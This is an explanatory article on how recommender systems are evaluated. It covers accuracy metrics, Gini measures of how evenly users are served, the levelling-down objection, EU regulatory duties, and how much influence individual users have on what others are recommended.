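# Balance and fairness in the evaluation of recommender systems

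## How recommenders are scored, and what an average hides

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a large catalogue, such as ten films out of fifty thousand or a page of job openings. Researchers usually score such a system by its accuracy, which is how well each list matches items the user has liked, and report the mean score across users. But the same mean can result from very different sets of individual scores. Since about 2017, this has led researchers to study how evenly a recommender serves its users and how evenly those users share influence over what it recommends to others.

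### Learning from recorded behaviour

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on what users with similar records liked. The records form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Some entries are explicit ratings, such as four stars out of five. Others are implicit, such as a click or a purchase that the operator treats as a sign of liking. Nearly all the cells are empty because people rate only a small fraction of any catalogue. The algorithm's task, as Zangerle and Bauer explain in *Evaluating Recommender Systems*, is to predict the missing entries. The untried items with the highest predictions make up the user's top-k list, where k is the number of items displayed, often ten.

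A nearest-neighbour method predicts how Anna would rate a film by comparing her row with everyone else's, keeping the users whose ratings most resemble hers, and averaging the ratings those neighbours gave the film, with more weight on the closer ones. Suppose one neighbour, with a similarity of 0.9 to Anna, gave the film five stars, and another, with a similarity of 0.6, gave it three. The prediction is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 4.2 stars. A variant compares columns instead of rows and recommends items whose ratings resemble those of items Anna already rated highly.

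Matrix factorization compresses the table. For each user $u$ the program learns a short list of numbers $p_u$, and for each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_f p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

If the model gives each user and each film two numbers, a user at (1.5, 0.5) and a film at (2, 1) have a predicted rating of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 stars. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Training typically starts from random values and adjusts them until the squared errors $(r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2$, summed over all the known ratings, are small, usually with a penalty on large values to keep the model from memorising the data. Each rating adds one term to the sum, so a user with 1,000 ratings contributes a hundred times as many terms as a user with ten.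 Training can therefore introduce an imbalance between users before anyone scores the recommendation lists.

Neural networks and, more recently, large language models also serve as recommenders. Evaluators can score their lists in the same way.

### Testing on data held back from training

An offline evaluation uses records of past behaviour instead of live users. The evaluator hides part of the data, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks each user's top-k list against the hidden part. Evaluators often set aside a third part, the validation set, to choose settings such as the length of the lists $p_u$ and $q_i$.

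If the evaluator splits the data at random, a user's behaviour from June can end up in the training set and the same user's behaviour from March in the test set. The model then trains on events that would still be in the future when it makes the recommendation. Recent work therefore favours a single cut-off date for all users, according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen.

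The alternatives to offline tests are user studies, in which a few recruits try a prototype, and online tests, in which an operator shows different versions of the system to real customers. Both cost far more, so offline tests dominate the literature. Zangerle and Bauer cite a review of research-paper recommenders by Joeran Beel and colleagues, in which 69% of the approaches had an offline evaluation and 21% had no evaluation.

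Offline tests cannot avoid the problem of missing ratings. If a user never came across a film, the dataset has no rating for it, and the evaluator normally counts it as not relevant. Recommending that film then scores as a miss, even if the user would have loved it. Offline scores can therefore understate how good a recommender is, and a low score is only weak evidence of a bad one.

### Scoring one list by hand

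Suppose a user has exactly two liked films in the hidden data, and two recommenders each include both films in a list of five. The first recommender places them first and third, and the second places them fourth and fifth.

Precision at k is the share of the k places that hold liked items. Here it is 2/5 = 0.4 for both recommenders, which is also the highest value possible, since there are only two liked films to find. People look at the top of a list first, though, and precision takes no account of order. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) does. In its usual form, a liked item in place $r$ earns a credit of $1/\log_2(r+1)$. The evaluator adds up the credits and divides by the total that the best possible order would have earned:

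$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} rel_r / \log_2(r+1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}$$

where $rel_r$ is 1 if the user liked the item in place $r$ and 0 otherwise.

| Place | Credit if liked | First recommender | Second recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | liked | |
| 2 | 0.631 | | |
| 3 | 0.500 | liked | |
| 4 | 0.431 | | liked |
| 5 | 0.387 | | liked |
| Sum of credits | | 1.500 | 0.818 |

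The ideal order has the two liked films in places 1 and 2, for a total of 1.631. So the first recommender's NDCG is 1.500/1.631 = 0.92 and the second's is 0.818/1.631 = 0.50.

Recommenders are often scored on novelty and diversity as well as accuracy. *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, by Vargas and Castells, defines novelty as how different an item is from what the user, or the whole community, has seen before. It defines diversity as how different the items in a set are from one another, commonly computed as the average distance between all pairs of items in a list.

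### Two systems with the same mean

All of these are scores for one user's list, and the usual next step is to average them. Here are two imaginary systems, each with five users:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Mean NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A results table that gives only the last column would present A and B as equally good, even though they perform very differently for users 4 and 5. An NDCG of 0.9 is roughly what the first recommender scored in the hand-scored example. A score near 0.1 could come from a user with five liked films in the hidden data who gets a list of five containing just one of them, in last place, which scores 0.13.

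The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, puts a number on the difference. It compares every user with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2\,n^2\,\bar x}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of user $i$, $n$ is the number of users and $\bar x$ is the mean score. In system A every gap between users is zero, so $G = 0$. System B has ten pairs of users. Four pairs contain a user at 0.9 and one at 0.1, a gap of 0.8 each. Four more contain user 3 and have a gap of 0.4 each. The other two pairs, the two users at 0.9 and the two at 0.1, have no gap. The gaps add up to 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.8, and the double sum counts each pair twice, giving 9.6. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 0.5 = 25, so $G = 9.6/25 = 0.384$.

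The index for five people is 0.8 when one of them has everything. In general, the maximum for $n$ people is $(n-1)/n$, which is close to 1 only when $n$ is large.

The index is relative, so if every user's NDCG in system B fell by half, $G$ would still be 0.384. A third system that gave all five users an NDCG of 0.1 would have a perfect Gini index of 0, like A's, but would serve no user better than B serves its worst-off users. The index therefore makes sense only alongside the mean NDCG. It also doesn't depend on which users have which scores. If users 4 and 5 were the only two women in the data, $G$ would not change, although other measures do detect this kind of gap in accuracy between groups.

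Some of the spread in real data is also noise. A user with a single liked item in the hidden part can only get an NDCG@5 of 0, 0.39, 0.43, 0.5, 0.63 or 1, depending on where the recommender ranks that item. Scores across thousands of such users would vary widely even if the recommender served them all equally well over a year.

### Receivers and sources

In collaborative filtering, users also supply the data behind other people's recommendations. Anna's predicted rating of 4.2 stars was based on two strangers' ratings. If the first stranger deletes her account and no other neighbour takes her place, the prediction drops to 3 stars and the film may fall off Anna's list. User influence is how much other users' lists change when one user's data is removed.

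A recommender can be uneven in how well it serves its users or in how much each user influences its recommendations. It may give everyone an NDCG of 0.5 while a few heavy raters determine most of what everyone sees, or it may draw on all its users about equally and still serve some of them badly. The Gini formula can measure both kinds of unevenness, with $x_i$ as either the accuracy of user $i$'s recommendations or user $i$'s influence.

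A figure like 0.384 describes balance, the evenness of some quantity across users. Fairness is that evenness judged against a standard of who is owed what. Rampisela mentions an argument by Yashar Deldjoo and colleagues that paying customers should get better recommendations than non-paying ones. On that view, if users 1 and 2 in system B pay for the service, B's imbalance might be fair, and A's perfect balance might not be. Michael Ekstrand, who works on fair recommendation at Drexel University, called fairness "complex, multifaceted, contextual, and contested" at a 2024 seminar that Bauer, Said and Zangerle document in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*. Discussing balance first lets people agree on the number before they argue about the standard.

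Recommendations also affect the people who supply the items. On a music service, performers and labels earn nothing from a song that never appears in anyone's list. User-side fairness is mostly about how accuracy is distributed across users, while item-side fairness is mostly about exposure, meaning how often, and how high in the lists, an item or its supplier appears. One way to compute exposure is to add up the NDCG credits for each position an item occupies, so a song in first place on one list (credit 1) and third place on another (credit 0.5) has an exposure of 1.5. The items can also be people, as when a recruiting site ranks applicants for an employer.

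The total exposure available to items is fixed. If a thousand users each get ten recommendations, there are ten thousand places, and a place that goes to one song is unavailable to all the others. Accuracy isn't limited in this way, since one user's list can get better without making anyone else's worse. Exposure and accuracy can also conflict. Adding little-known films to everybody's lists spreads exposure more evenly, but the general audience may like its recommendations less.

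### How evaluation widened

Researchers criticised accuracy as too narrow a measure long before the work on fairness. In 2004 Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues published an early and influential guide to evaluating collaborative filtering. They stressed that algorithms rank differently on different datasets and that evaluations have different goals. Besides accuracy, they discussed novelty and coverage, which is the share of the catalogue that a system can recommend. Two years later Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan published a paper subtitled "how accuracy metrics have hurt recommender systems". At the 2024 seminar Jürgen Ziegler still cited it for the point that accuracy scores may correlate only weakly with the quality that people perceive. In 2010 Mouzhi Ge and colleagues published a paper on measuring coverage and serendipity, the quality of being both surprising and useful.

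In 2011 Vargas and Castells found that most existing measures of novelty and diversity ignored the order of the list and gave full credit for novel items that the user would not like. Their scheme weights each item's novelty by the probability that the user will see the item and find it relevant, so an obscure film that the user would hate adds almost nothing to the score. They also observed that most authors treated novelty and diversity as goals opposed to accuracy and looked for the best compromise. Later work on fairness largely adopted this framing.

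Some of this work already came close to measuring exposure. Gediminas Adomavicius and YoungOk Kwon counted how many different items a system recommends across all its users, and raised that number by moving less popular items up the lists while trying to keep the loss of accuracy small. Their count covered the catalogue as a whole and did not measure whether any particular supplier or user was treated fairly.

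Fairness became a subject of its own around 2017. That year Sirui Yao and Bert Huang proposed measures of whether a recommender's prediction errors fall differently on disadvantaged and advantaged groups of users, and Robin Burke argued that a recommender may have to be fair to the people who receive recommendations, to those who supply the items, or to both. The term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates from the same year. But Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) write in *De-centering the (Traditional) user* that researchers still evaluate almost exclusively the experience of the end user. Researchers usually report that experience as a mean.

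### What European law requires

Papers on fair recommendation often give the law as a reason for the work. Rampisela, for example, writes that the European Union's AI Act makes fairness "compulsory" in AI applications such as recommender systems, but the text of the Act does not support this for most recommenders.

The Act covers recommenders in principle, since its definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces beside *Article 6*, includes software that generates recommendations. But the duty to deal with bias applies only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of those systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find.

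Stand-alone software can be classed as high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. The list covers recruitment, including the placing of targeted job advertisements, but not recommending films, songs, news or products. Nearly every personalised recommender profiles people, but the Act's rule that profiling makes a system high-risk applies only to systems "referred to in Annex III", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article shows. Profiling therefore does not bring a film recommender into the high-risk class.

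According to the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a job recommender is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to rank candidates and suggest openings to jobseekers, but not if a candidate uses it on her own account to rank vacancies for herself alone. The same algorithm could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on who runs it and for what purpose.

These duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their starting date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It also allows providers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps operators who want to compare accuracy between ethnic groups, because they need to know or estimate which group each person belongs to.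 But the new article "does not create any obligation" to do so.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), comes closer to a general rule, but only for the largest companies. It places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a threshold given in the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the Act requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems, and Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate steps against the risks. For example, according to Recital 94, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, a platform should, where necessary, adjust its recommender to prevent or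 minimise biases that lead to discrimination against people in vulnerable situations.

Smaller platforms have no such duty under the Act. It requires every online platform that uses a recommender to be transparent about how the recommendations come about, according to a 2023 summary in Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. Neither Article 10 of the AI Act nor Article 34 of the Digital Services Act specifies how to measure unevenness or how large a gap is too large, so a platform with system B's scores would have to decide for itself whether 0.384 is a problem.

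## The view that accuracy should remain the main yardstick

Few researchers argue in print that accuracy should be the main measure of a recommender, but most evaluate as if it were. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) states the view openly, calling accuracy the most important metric because recommending is about "understanding the user and suggesting what he really likes", though it adds that very accurate recommenders are not always good ones. Someone who holds this view can still accept that system B, with its scores from 0.9 down to 0.1, has a problem. They think evaluators should first ask how well the lists match what people like, and treat evenness as a secondary check.

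### What researchers report

No one seems to have counted how many papers across the whole field report only accuracy, and the closest figures come from reviews of narrower areas. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews studies that try to correct the biases that build up when a recommender retrains on reactions to its own suggestions. Of these studies, 54% measured only performance, such as NDCG or click-through rate, 17% measured only fairness, and 29% measured both.

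*Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) reviews 57 papers on evaluation from 2017 to 2022. Precision appears in 22 of them, NDCG in 20, and recall, the share of a user's liked items that reach the list, in 17. Eighteen papers use a single metric. Only two of the named metrics are designed to measure fairness. Both come from the same paper and compare popular items with unpopular ones. The reviewers warn that their sample does not represent the field at large, though specialists in evaluation presumably use, if anything, a wider range of measures than other researchers.

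The most recent count, in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026), covers 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference, between 2020 and 2025. NDCG appears with recall in 19 papers and with a Gini index in three, while measures such as diversity and fairness appear "only sporadically". Many of these papers repeat older experiments and so start from older metrics, but researchers often added other metrics and seldom added fairness.

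Researchers also use accuracy to choose which version of an algorithm to test. They usually try many settings and keep the most accurate, as Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Broadening the Scope*. They trained five algorithms with 32 settings each and kept the setting with the best NDCG for each algorithm. On data from the book site Goodreads, the most accurate algorithm scored 0.127 and took 0.9% of its recommendations from the less popular part of the catalogue, while the least accurate scored 0.066 and took 71% from that part.

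### Why put accuracy first

The simplest argument for this view is that a reader who wants a good novel would probably choose the first of those two algorithms. People use a recommender to find things they like. They cannot see how evenly it serves other users, and that evenness does not improve their own recommendations.

Unequal scores also do not necessarily mean that the system treats anyone badly. If Anna has rated 500 films and Ben five, the system has far more data on Anna, and no algorithm can recover tastes that Ben has never revealed. If a user has rare tastes, the system has few similar users to learn from. Some gaps come from the scoring alone. Suppose the hidden data contain ten or more films that Anna liked but only one that Ben liked. A perfect recommender would have a precision at 10 of 1.0 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben, because only one of Ben's ten recommendations could match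 a liked film. The Gini index for the pair would be 0.41, close to the two-person maximum of 0.5, even though both lists are as good as possible.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies an old argument from political philosophy, the levelling-down objection, to software. If fairness means only that the gap between groups is small, a developer can achieve it by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to anyone.

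The two lists scored by hand in the previous section are enough to show this. Let Anna have her two liked films in places 1 and 3 of her list, for an NDCG of 0.92, and Ben have his in places 4 and 5, for 0.50. There are three ways to change the lists:

| | Anna | Ben | Mean | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Move Anna's films down to places 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
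| Move Ben's films up to places 2 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Move Anna's films up to places 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The Gini index is best in the second row, where Anna has lost a good list and Ben has gained nothing, and worst in the last row, where Anna gains and Ben loses nothing. The second row has the worst mean, and most people would also rank it last.

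Recommenders are especially vulnerable to this objection because accuracy, unlike exposure, has no fixed total. A program that re-ranks lists only to close the accuracy gap between users can do so by making Anna's list worse and leaving Ben's unchanged. The objection is weaker for exposure, since any exposure one song loses goes to another.

### What the levelling-down objection supports

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers first reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point further false alarms become unacceptable, though a gap between the groups remains. The developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, but then more cancers go undetected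 and no Black patient is better off.

Levelling down also happens in ordinary software. The three researchers ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, under three definitions of fairness, after making the model complex enough to treat the groups differently. Each time, the gap closed partly because the worse-off group's result rose and partly because the better-off group's fell. They also cite work by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group. None of these systems was a recommender, so it is still unclear how often levelling down happens in recommendation.

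Their explanation makes it harder to use the objection in defence of accuracy. A rule that two groups must have equal recall is satisfied at 90%, at 50% or at zero. Developers then choose the equal solution with the highest overall accuracy. Changing results where the classifier is unsure reduces overall accuracy least, and such cases exist in both groups, so the better-served group loses some of its correct results. Levelling down comes from maximising accuracy under an equality rule, so either the rule or the goal of maximising accuracy could be changed.

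Their own remedy is a minimum standard for every group, which they call levelling up. For Anna and Ben, a minimum NDCG of 0.6 would rule out every row of the table except the one in which Ben's list improves. That row also has the highest mean, but the two rules can lead to different choices. The last row, with scores of 1.00 and 0.50, has a mean of 0.75, which is higher than that of a recommender that gives both users 0.70, but only the latter meets the minimum. The levelling-down objection does not settle this case, because Ben gains from Anna's loss. The objection shows that equality should not be the only target, but not how much weight the worst-served users should have.

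### Are rare tastes an excuse?

The argument from rare tastes attributes a low score to the user, but the way engineers built the model can also cause it. Suppose that, of three films, nine users like only A and B, and a tenth user likes only C. Each like counts as 1 and everything else as 0. If the matrix factorization described earlier has one number for each user and each film, its best fit reproduces the nine users' data exactly and predicts 0 for the tenth user on all three films. The total squared error is 1. Fitting the tenth user instead would leave an error of 18, one for each like of the other nine. With two numbers for each user and each film, the model fits all ten users perfectly.

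*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) proves a general version of this. When a majority and a minority like different items and the recommender can learn only a limited amount, it drops the minority's preferences and recommends popular items they do not want. The paper also tests a remedy on Goodreads data, using a small language model trained to recommend young-adult books. The records were altered so that 80% of the readers with mainstream tastes also appeared to have read some niche authors. Recommendations for the readers who wanted those authors improved markedly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This result suggests that the low scores were partly avoidable.

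### The McNamara fallacy

A different objection is that researchers use accuracy because it is convenient. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) accuse their field of deciding by numbers alone, and by the numbers that are easiest to collect. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense who reputedly relied too heavily on such figures during the Vietnam War. Jannach and Bauer examined 117 papers on recommenders from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. Almost three in four papers at the RecSys conference did the same.

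Their main complaint is that a better offline score may not mean a better recommender. They cite Netflix and half a dozen other studies in which offline results poorly predicted how an algorithm performed in use. A shop's recommender can predict a purchase perfectly and still be useless if the customer was going to buy the item anyway. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) make a similar point about models that predict a user's next click, which are rewarded in testing for finding what the person found without help. They call the focus on accuracy misguided and even detrimental, and report that reviewers have objected to their studies of people for not including an improved algorithm.

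This is good evidence against treating NDCG as a measure of how useful a list is. It is a much weaker argument for fairness measures, because a Gini index computed from NDCG scores has the same defect. The gap between two people's scores can't reliably show how unequally a recommender serves them if the scores themselves are poor indicators of how well it serves each person.

Researchers seem to leave evenness out more from habit and the need to compare results with earlier papers than for convenience. An evaluator who reports a mean NDCG has already computed every user's score, and the Gini index takes one more line of code. Jannach and Bauer themselves grant that the standard test is repeatable and works for any kind of item, and that relevance matters to any successful recommender.

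### The magic barrier

People who rate the same film twice often give it different ratings. In their 2004 guide to evaluation, Herlocker and colleagues suggested that this inconsistency sets a limit, which they called the magic barrier, on measured accuracy. They had noticed that quite different algorithms tended to get similar scores.

The reasoning is easiest to see with star ratings. Let $t$ be a user's settled opinion of a film and $p$ the prediction. The rating $r$ in the data is $t$ plus a random error, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and is unrelated to the prediction. The expected squared error is then

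$$E\big[(r-p)^2\big] = (t-p)^2 + \sigma^2$$

If users' ratings vary around their settled opinions with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, even a program that knew those opinions would have a root-mean-square error of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.6 stars and a model's root-mean-square error is 0.75, its error against users' settled opinions is $\sqrt{0.75^2 - 0.6^2} = 0.45$ stars. Ranking scores such as NDCG have no similarly simple formula, but this variation affects them too, because a film that a user rates four stars in March and three in June may or may not count as liked, depending on which rating was recorded.

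The barrier that noisy ratings place on measured accuracy helps the accuracy view in one respect. Suppose the model misjudges Anna's and Ben's real opinions by 0.3 stars each, but Anna rates consistently ($\sigma = 0.4$) and Ben erratically ($\sigma = 1.0$). The measured errors are 0.50 and 1.04 stars. The model appears to serve Ben about twice as badly, but the whole difference comes from the inconsistency of his own ratings.

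The case for accuracy as the main yardstick is weaker when researchers choose between algorithms based on small gains. Said and colleagues note that most studies report a single run, although the random starting values can change the result. Undisclosed choices in the test set-up sometimes shift scores by more than the reported improvement. If the difference between two algorithms is smaller than these shifts, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and a researcher can choose the more balanced one with no measurable loss of accuracy.

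### What users think

If people use a recommender only to find items they like, we would expect them to care little about fairness to others, but researchers have rarely asked them whether they do. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that technical papers dominate research on the subject, and lists a 2021 study by Nasim Sonboli and colleagues among the exceptions that explore what users think.

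A later survey, *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), describes an experiment in which people who saw lists adjusted for fairness reported noticing the improvement only when an explanation pointed it out. This fits the claim that people respond to relevance rather than fairness. But users see only their own lists and cannot tell whether other people get worse ones, so failing to notice unfairness doesn't mean they don't mind it.

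Some evidence suggests that people think about other users' recommendations. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. Some such users want to promote creators they believe the platform suppresses, but others may have different motives. The figure does not show how many acted out of fairness, or how much relevance anyone would give up for it. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people choose between a better list for themselves and a fairer system for everyone, with a known loss of relevance.

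### Which inequalities count as faults

Someone who puts accuracy first because users want items they like still has to object to some inequalities. If engineers can close a gap without making anyone's list worse, the gap is a fault even by mean accuracy, because closing it raises the mean. The tenth user in the film example is such a case, and so is a list with almost nothing its user likes, if the same data could produce a better one. Users 4 and 5 of system B, who score 0.1, want items they like as much as users 1 and 2 do.

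On this view, it is not a fault that Anna's list is better than Ben's when she has rated 500 films and he has rated five, provided that his list is as good as five ratings allow. A gap between women and men with equally long histories and equally common tastes would need explaining, because neither factor could account for it. Finding such a gap requires a measure of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such measures as a warning that something may be wrong, but they object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

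## The view that a few users should not shape everyone's recommendations

Accuracy measures describe the lists that users receive, but some researchers also ask whose data those lists depend on. If a few dozen people largely determine what thousands of others see, their tastes have an influence that nobody chose to give them, and the people who get the recommendations cannot tell. Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher (2019), in *Power of the Few*, make the fullest case for measuring this influence. They warn that concentrated influence can bias a system towards certain items, make its recommendations less diverse and make deliberate manipulation easier. They argue that evaluators should know how unequal influence is, without claiming that unequal influence is always unfair.

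### Hiding one user at a time

In 2005 Al Mamunur Rashid, George Karypis and John Riedl published a way to measure influence that works for any algorithm. They hid one user's ratings, had the system predict everybody else's ratings again, and recorded how far the predictions shifted. Repeating this for every user, called a leave-one-out analysis, gives each one an influence score. In the earlier example, the neighbour who deleted her account had an influence of 1.2 stars on Anna's predicted rating.

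Measuring influence this way is slow because it needs a fresh set of predictions for every user, so Meister, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024) also looked for a shortcut in *Removing Bad Influence*. They used ratings from the film site MovieLens and two nearest-neighbour methods. The user-based method compares users' rows in the ratings table, and the item-based method compares films' columns. A formula built from simple facts about each user, such as how many films they had rated, closely reproduced the measured influence. The squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.94 for the user-based method and 0.99 for the item-based one.

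Eskandanian and colleagues object that most shifts in such a score make no difference to anyone. If Ben's predicted rating for a horror film drops from 2.1 stars to 1.4, he sees the same recommendations, since the film is outside his top ten at either rating. A drop from 4.31 to 4.29 can matter more if it moves a film from tenth place to eleventh.

### Comparing the lists themselves

Their alternative, the Influence Discrimination Model, compares each person's list before and after a user's removal:

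$$\text{influence}(u) = \sum_{v \neq u} \left(1 - \frac{|R_v \cap R_v^{-u}|}{|R_v \cup R_v^{-u}|}\right)$$

Here $R_v$ is the top-k list for user $v$ when the system has everyone's data, and $R_v^{-u}$ is $v$'s list when user $u$'s data is missing. The fraction is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Subtracting it from 1 gives the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when the lists contain the same items and 1 when they have none in common.

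Take two ten-item lists that share eight items. Between them they contain twelve different items, so the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. For other amounts of change, the distance is:

| Items replaced, out of ten | Items in both lists | Different items in total | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 0.57 |
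| 10 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

If removing one user replaces two recommended items for each of 300 people and changes nothing for anyone else, that user's influence is 300 × 0.33, or about 100.

The measure ignores order, so the distance stays at 0 when a film falls from first place to tenth, although the film's NDCG credit falls from 1 to 0.29. It also doesn't distinguish better lists from worse ones, so a user who improves 300 lists gets the same score as one who spoils them. A low score can reflect a lack of personalization. If a system shows everyone the same ten bestsellers, no user has much influence, because the lists hardly change when any one person leaves. The concern about a few powerful users is therefore how unevenly influence is distributed, not how much of it there is.

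### A long tail in three datasets

Eskandanian and colleagues computed the influence of every user in three datasets. The first has a million ratings of 3,702 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. The second is a sample of 1,527 users of the job site Xing, with 96,035 reactions to 35,202 jobs. The researchers converted these reactions into ratings based on how much interest each showed, giving the most weight to clicks on the reply button or application form. The third covers 4,100 users and 15,000 books from the Book-Crossing dataset. They ran two algorithms on each dataset: user-based nearest neighbours and non-negative matrix factorization, in which none of the learned numbers can be negative.

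A small number of users had a great deal of influence, and the vast majority had little. The size of this gap depended on the settings. Using more numbers to represent each user and item increased the influence of the top users on MovieLens but reduced it on Book-Crossing. On Xing, a model that used very few numbers had almost no influential users. Matrix factorization generally gave the top users a wider reach than nearest neighbours did. An engineer who changes one of these settings to gain accuracy may therefore unintentionally change who has influence.

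The influential users also differed by algorithm. They tended to be typical users under nearest neighbours, because someone who resembles many others serves as a neighbour to them. Nearly all the influential users under matrix factorization had unusual tastes, far from the majority and not very like one another's. The number of items a person had rated only weakly predicted influence under both methods once the researchers accounted for other features, such as how often the person served as somebody's neighbour.

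From these results they propose measuring influence alongside accuracy, novelty and diversity, "especially when balance and fairness are important considerations". They argue for this partly because they saw "no clear relation" between a model's accuracy and the dominance of its influential users, which would mean that accuracy scores cannot be used in place of influence scores. But they reached this by comparing the most accurate settings with plots of influence, and did not compute a correlation. They report accuracy only for each algorithm's best setting on each dataset. Nearest neighbours led by 0.01 in precision at 10 on all three datasets (0.27 against 0.26, 0.35 against 0.34 and 0.03 against 0.02), and also generally gave the top users less reach. If anything, this hints that the less dominated system was slightly more accurate, but three gaps of this size can neither establish a relation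 nor rule one out. A proper test would record accuracy and the inequality of influence at every setting, over several runs.

Precision on the Book-Crossing dataset was 0.02, which means that one recommended book in fifty matched something in the hidden data. The influential users had their widest reach on this dataset, but much of their influence may have only replaced one poor suggestion with another.

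### Fifty job seekers

*Power of the Few* reports its most striking result for matrix factorization on data from Xing, where the 50 most influential users, 3% of the sample, change 40% of the recommendations for about 55% of users, or some 840 people.

The 40% threshold is a Jaccard distance of 0.4, which is not the same as four items in ten. Replacing $m$ items in a list of ten gives a distance of $2m/(10+m)$, which equals 0.4 when $m$ is 2.5. Only whole items can be replaced, so a person reaches the threshold when three of her ten jobs change.

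It is also unclear how the paper combines the 50 people's influence. Its formula counts a user once if removing any single one of the 50 changes her list by at least the threshold. According to the accompanying text, however, the researchers add up the influence values of the 50. If they summed the distances, three removals that each replace only one job on a user's list, a distance of about 0.18 each, would total about 0.55, and she would count as heavily influenced. Neither calculation removes all 50 people at once, which would be the natural test of a claim about their collective influence.

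Even on the stricter reading, each user has 50 chances to be counted. If each removal had an independent 1.6% chance of changing three jobs on a user's list, $1 - 0.984^{50}$, or 55%, of users would be affected. The paper does not include a comparison with 50 randomly chosen users, which would show how much of the figure comes from these particular people.

### Lists that change for no particular reason

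Random comparisons matter here because a very small change in the data can alter some recommenders' lists. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) tested four neural models that predict a person's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones, using records of music playing, location check-ins, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. The experiments deleted, added or altered a single random interaction by one user and retrained the model. The ranked lists changed drastically for all users, even with all randomness removed from the training so that only the data differed.

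Accuracy barely changed. For one model, the share of tests in which the right item reached the top ten fell from 0.8976 to 0.8968. Many items probably have nearly equal scores, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to reorder them. In such a model almost any user would have a high influence score, and an evaluator could not use it to identify whose tastes had shaped the lists. When Oh and colleagues chose the altered interaction for its large effect, the top-ten lists changed more for people who already got inaccurate recommendations than for those who got accurate ones.

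Unlearning means removing the effect of someone's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Obliviate* (2026) bases its unlearning method on the observation that a deletion typically affects only a small subset of users and items. This differs from what Oh and colleagues found, but both results may be right because the models differ. In matrix factorization, deleted ratings directly affect only the numbers for the users and items involved, and reach other people through the items they share. Most of the models that Oh and colleagues tested are based on recurrent neural networks, which apply the same weights to everyone's history, so one changed interaction can change every user's recommendations.

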